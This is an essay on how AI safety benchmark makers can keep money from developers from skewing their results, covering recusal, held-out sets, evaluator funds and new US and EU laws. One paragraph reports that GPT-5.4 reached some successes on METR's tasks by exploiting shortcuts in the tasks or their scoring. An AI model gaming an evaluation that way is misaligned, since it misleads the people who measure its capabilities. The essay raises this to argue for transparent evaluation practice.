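An evaluator with the right to publish may also choose not to. SecureBio publishes results where it considers disclosure appropriate. That is sensible for biological hazards, but readers can't tell whether the evaluator withheld a report out of caution or to spare a client. A public register would help if evaluators entered each test before starting it. If an evaluator registered 12 tests and published 10 reports, readers could ask about the other two.

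### Equal terms for developers

An evaluator that sells practice items can offer every developer the same items and the same number of official test runs, on the same day and at the same price. This would rule out exclusive access like OpenAI's to FrontierMath. Developers could help enforce the rule, because any that heard of a rival's better deal would have good reason to complain. A published price list and access log would let everyone else check compliance too. Adan and colleagues propose something similar for joint government tests, where organisers would write down the terms, length and renewal of access and share them with all participants.

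Equal prices don't produce equal access, though. The largest developers could easily afford a $200,000 licence, but a university group that trains small models couldn't. The evaluator could charge on a sliding scale or give small developers free licences. Equal terms also don't help buyers if the benchmark is too lenient to everyone.

### Keeping sales away from grading

Graders should not learn from sales staff which clients are unhappy. An evaluator can remove the names of systems before grading, forbid sales staff to discuss grades, and make sure that no grader's pay depends on sales. These steps protect borderline grades but are less useful for decisions made before grading, such as which hazards to include. In a five-person organisation, the same director may both negotiate contracts and settle disputed grades.

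Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Their model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. Congress passed it after the energy company Enron collapsed. According to Tech Policy Press, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars from consulting for the company and overlooked signs of fraud. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company from selling a developer both a safety test and the training to pass it. Practice items also help a client prepare for the test, so the same reasoning might justify barring an evaluator from licensing them to developers it ranks.

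Outsiders can check whether an evaluator favors paying clients by regrading a sample of responses without knowing whose they are. Suppose they regrade 500 passing responses from paying clients and 500 from other developers, and overturn 12% of the clients' passes and 5% of the others. The 95% margin of error on that 7-point difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

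### Recusal

According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, people shouldn't evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. The rule matters because some of the specialists who can do the work come from AI companies and, as Tech Policy Press points out, usually can't sell their shares for some time.

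Recusing people who own shares in a developer doesn't address conflicts that come from friendships or the hope of a job. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving from a developer to an auditor or back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, which can reduce bias from familiarity. However, a new team needs time to learn the system, and Gujarat's auditors misreported despite a three-year limit on working for the same factory.

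Recusal's greater weakness is that it works for individuals but not for whole organisations. If one developer supplies a third of an evaluator's income, all the evaluator's staff have an interest in keeping that developer happy, so no disinterested colleague can take over the grading. For personal interests, the evaluator could publish the number of recusals and the general reasons without revealing anyone's finances. An accrediting body could check the declarations.

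### A test set that nobody can buy

Vals AI and MLCommons base their published scores on items that they don't give to developers. SecureBio keeps held-out sets that it shares with nobody outside the organisation, and regularly compares models' performance on them with their performance on its other items. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. When it runs its other private items for companies, it doesn't give them the solutions or scoring information. It reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't tell which tasks to practise.

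This is probably the most valuable safeguard for a three-tier benchmark, because a developer can't buy the answers at any price. The developer can still tune its system on similar practice items, or record the held-out prompts when they pass through its servers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that addresses the second risk. Three Google DeepMind researchers say Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and they expect the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

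No evaluator can prove that it has never sold a test item, but it could promise this in every licence. Clients would then have a claim against it if it sold the test set to one of their rivals.

### Who wrote the rules

The Forum last updated AEF-1 in December 2025. Its writers include people from the evaluation organisations METR and Transluce, and SecureBio says it helped develop the standard. According to Dave and colleagues, AEF-1 covers access to models, contingent pay and recusal. SecureBio's principles explain how it applies AEF-1, add some of its own rules and refer to a separate conflict-of-interest policy. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) comes from OpenAI, a developer whose models outside evaluators test.

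| Subject | AEF-1 | SecureBio's principles | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Calls for minimising conflicts of interest | Disclosed in every public report, including when there is none | Not covered |
| Pay that depends on results | Covered | Never accepted | Not covered |
| Personal interests | Recusal for shares in the company | Disclosure of other potential conflicts; separate policy | Not covered |
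| Control of methods | Evaluators keep their autonomy | SecureBio decides | Recommends set-ups, budgets and checks |
| Publication | Calls for transparent methods and results | Its own report, where disclosure is appropriate | What a report should contain, but not who may release it |
| Held-out items | SecureBio lists its rule as an addition to AEF-1 | Shared with nobody outside | Prefers private or new items where possible |

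Much of OpenAI's technical advice would also make it easier to notice when an evaluator favours its payer. For example, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability.) Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or their scoring. When METR discounted these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A paid evaluator could change a result considerably through such decisions, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified and why.

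OpenAI also sends evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. This can improve a test, because an evaluator with a poor set-up may miss a dangerous capability. In one set of cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. But OpenAI warns that evaluators could exaggerate a weakness in its safeguards if they give the attacker too large a budget. OpenAI may be right, but it has an interest in what counts as too large, so the evaluator should make the final decision.

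The playbook doesn't cover payment or publication, but it is a guide to methods, so this doesn't mean OpenAI opposes rules about them. An evaluator could still follow all of its advice without telling readers who paid for the evaluation.

SecureBio's principles have gaps too. They don't mention equal terms for developers or separating sales staff from graders, though these safeguards matter less for an organisation that mainly runs tests than for one that sells data. SecureBio also judges its own compliance, but it promises to keep a dated log of changes to the rules, so outsiders would at least notice if it relaxed one.

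### Funds that choose the evaluator

All of these safeguards leave the developer as the client. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would take over that role for what they call independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. It would work as follows:

1. A law would require developers to pay an evaluation fee into a common fund, on a sliding scale.
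2. Qualified evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee would check their expertise, staffing and security before comparing prices. If several qualified, it would choose by rotation or competition.
3. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement.
4. The fund would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it submitted the final assessment. The fund's administrator wouldn't need to see the findings.
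5. A reserve would pay for repeat tests and for reviews of disputed findings, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work.

The US already funds its regulator of company auditors through compulsory fees on companies and brokers. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the Food and Drug Administration, which has charged pharmaceutical companies for reviewing their drugs since 1992.

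The plan is mainly about testing AI systems, but part of the fund could also support benchmarks. It would offer open, time-limited grants for work such as reusable test methods, and anything produced for the public interest would be available to everyone on equal terms. If these grants covered the cost of replacing stale items, an evaluator would have a much weaker case for selling access to its dataset.

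A voluntary fund could start sooner. Koivula and Tlaie, in Tech Policy Press, suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For developers spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large US company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money.

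The drawback is that companies could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has some protection against this because Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund it for six years and can't take the money back. But in the long run, the board still depends on Meta to add more.

Both kinds of fund would probably be slower than a private contract. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If choosing an evaluator took four weeks and testing took another five, the evaluator's report could come out after the model's successor. A fund could save time by qualifying evaluators in advance and assigning them in rotation as soon as a developer announced a model.

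Evaluators chosen by a fund may also see less of the system. Developers now invite evaluators they know and decide how much to show them, and they might give strangers less time and fewer internal details. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions about access. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't get a pass by withholding information. The plan requires a law, and most of its institutions don't exist yet.

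### Public money

Government funding can remove the financial tie to developers altogether. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop evaluations: a government can build them itself, work with a contractor, give grants to outside groups, or leave the job to AI companies. NIST has launched a programme that tests AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A public agency doesn't need to sell practice items to fund such a programme.

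Governments have their own interests, however. They may want their country's companies to do well, and a new administration could cut the budget or drop a hazard from the list. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from political changes, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Salary caps are a problem because specialists could often earn far more from a developer.

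The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. But one committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. A benchmark maker could copy this by having one group write the items and another check the grades, and keeping funders out of both groups.

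Public money doesn't give an evaluator access to unreleased models, but many safety benchmarks don't need that access. A publicly funded group could test the household advice given by chatbots that anyone can use, although it might need the provider's permission to send thousands of risky prompts. Lacking special access would be a much greater problem if the group wanted to test an early version of a model or switch off the model's safeguards.

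### What the laws cover

California passed two relevant laws in September 2026, which Kalkar and colleagues summarise. One of them, SB 813, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the designation must obtain it by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A company that sells benchmark data can therefore ignore the law unless it wants the designation. If it does, the agency could reasonably ask how much of the company's income comes from developers.

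The other law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The register should make it easier to find out who audits AI systems. A company that only licenses test items doesn't assess its client's system, so it probably wouldn't count as an auditor.

Illinois goes further with SB 315. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from the developers, as quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. The law doesn't regulate sales of benchmark data, but it could discourage them, because an evaluator that earned a lot from licensing practice items to a developer might not qualify as its auditor. Much depends on how the state interprets financial independence, since the developer would presumably pay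 for the audit too.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot with up to five verification organisations. Companies that pass verification can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives them another reason to want a favourable result, so the organisations' independence matters more.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against them for publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

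The Code also says developers shouldn't train on these evaluators' test prompts or the models' responses without permission. This would help protect a held-out set that passes through a developer's servers. It wouldn't cover practice items that the developer had licensed, so the evaluator would still need a licence that forbids training on them. None of these rules directly controls who may buy benchmark data or on what terms.

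### A model disclosure statement

An evaluator can publish its own terms without a law requiring it. The statement below is for Hearth, a benchmark of household safety advice, and its maker, Lantern, both invented. A real statement would name the companies. Outsiders could ask developers to confirm the prices and the list of withdrawn systems, and could check the file's hash once Lantern released the items. They would need an accountant or an approved reviewer to confirm the income and recusals.

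Lantern, which runs the Hearth 2.0 benchmark, earns 30% of its income from developers that it ranks, and its rules reduce this conflict of interest but do not remove it. Last year it received $2.4 million: $1.2 million from foundations and public grants, $480,000 from buyers of its reports, $480,000 from eight developers that license practice items, and $240,000 from Company A to write new practice items on fire safety. Company A also holds a licence, so it supplied 12.5% of the total. Anyone may download 500 items under CC BY. Approved researchers may use 2,000 retired items, with the responses and grades, free of charge and publish their findings without Lantern's approval. Developers may license 5,000 practice items for $60,000 a year, or for nothing if they have fewer than 50 employees, but may not train on them. All published scores come from 5,000 other items, which Lantern has never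 sold or given to a developer and which Company A had no part in choosing. These prompts passed through ten developers' servers during testing. Seven developers agreed not to store them, and Lantern will replace the items before it tests the other three again. Of the 15 systems invited, 14 took the official test once each, and Lantern published all 14 results. Company B withdrew its smallest model after the practice test. Company A's system passed 93.0% of the practice items and 92.4% of the held-out items, with a margin of error of 1.0 point on the difference, but this comparison can't detect tuning that raised both scores. Graders didn't see the names of systems, and sales staff didn't see grades before publication. Two of the nine graders have a financial interest in a tested company and didn't grade its systems. Outside reviewers regraded 1,000 passes blind, half of them from licence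 holders, and overturned 6% of the licence holders' passes and 5% of the others, with a margin of error of 2.8 points on the difference. No payment depended on a result, and no developer could block or delay the results. Developers had ten working days to report errors and confidential details. They requested six changes and Lantern made four, none of which altered a score. Lantern published a hash of the test file before testing began, and two years after these results it will release the items, responses and grades, except for any that specialists consider hazardous.
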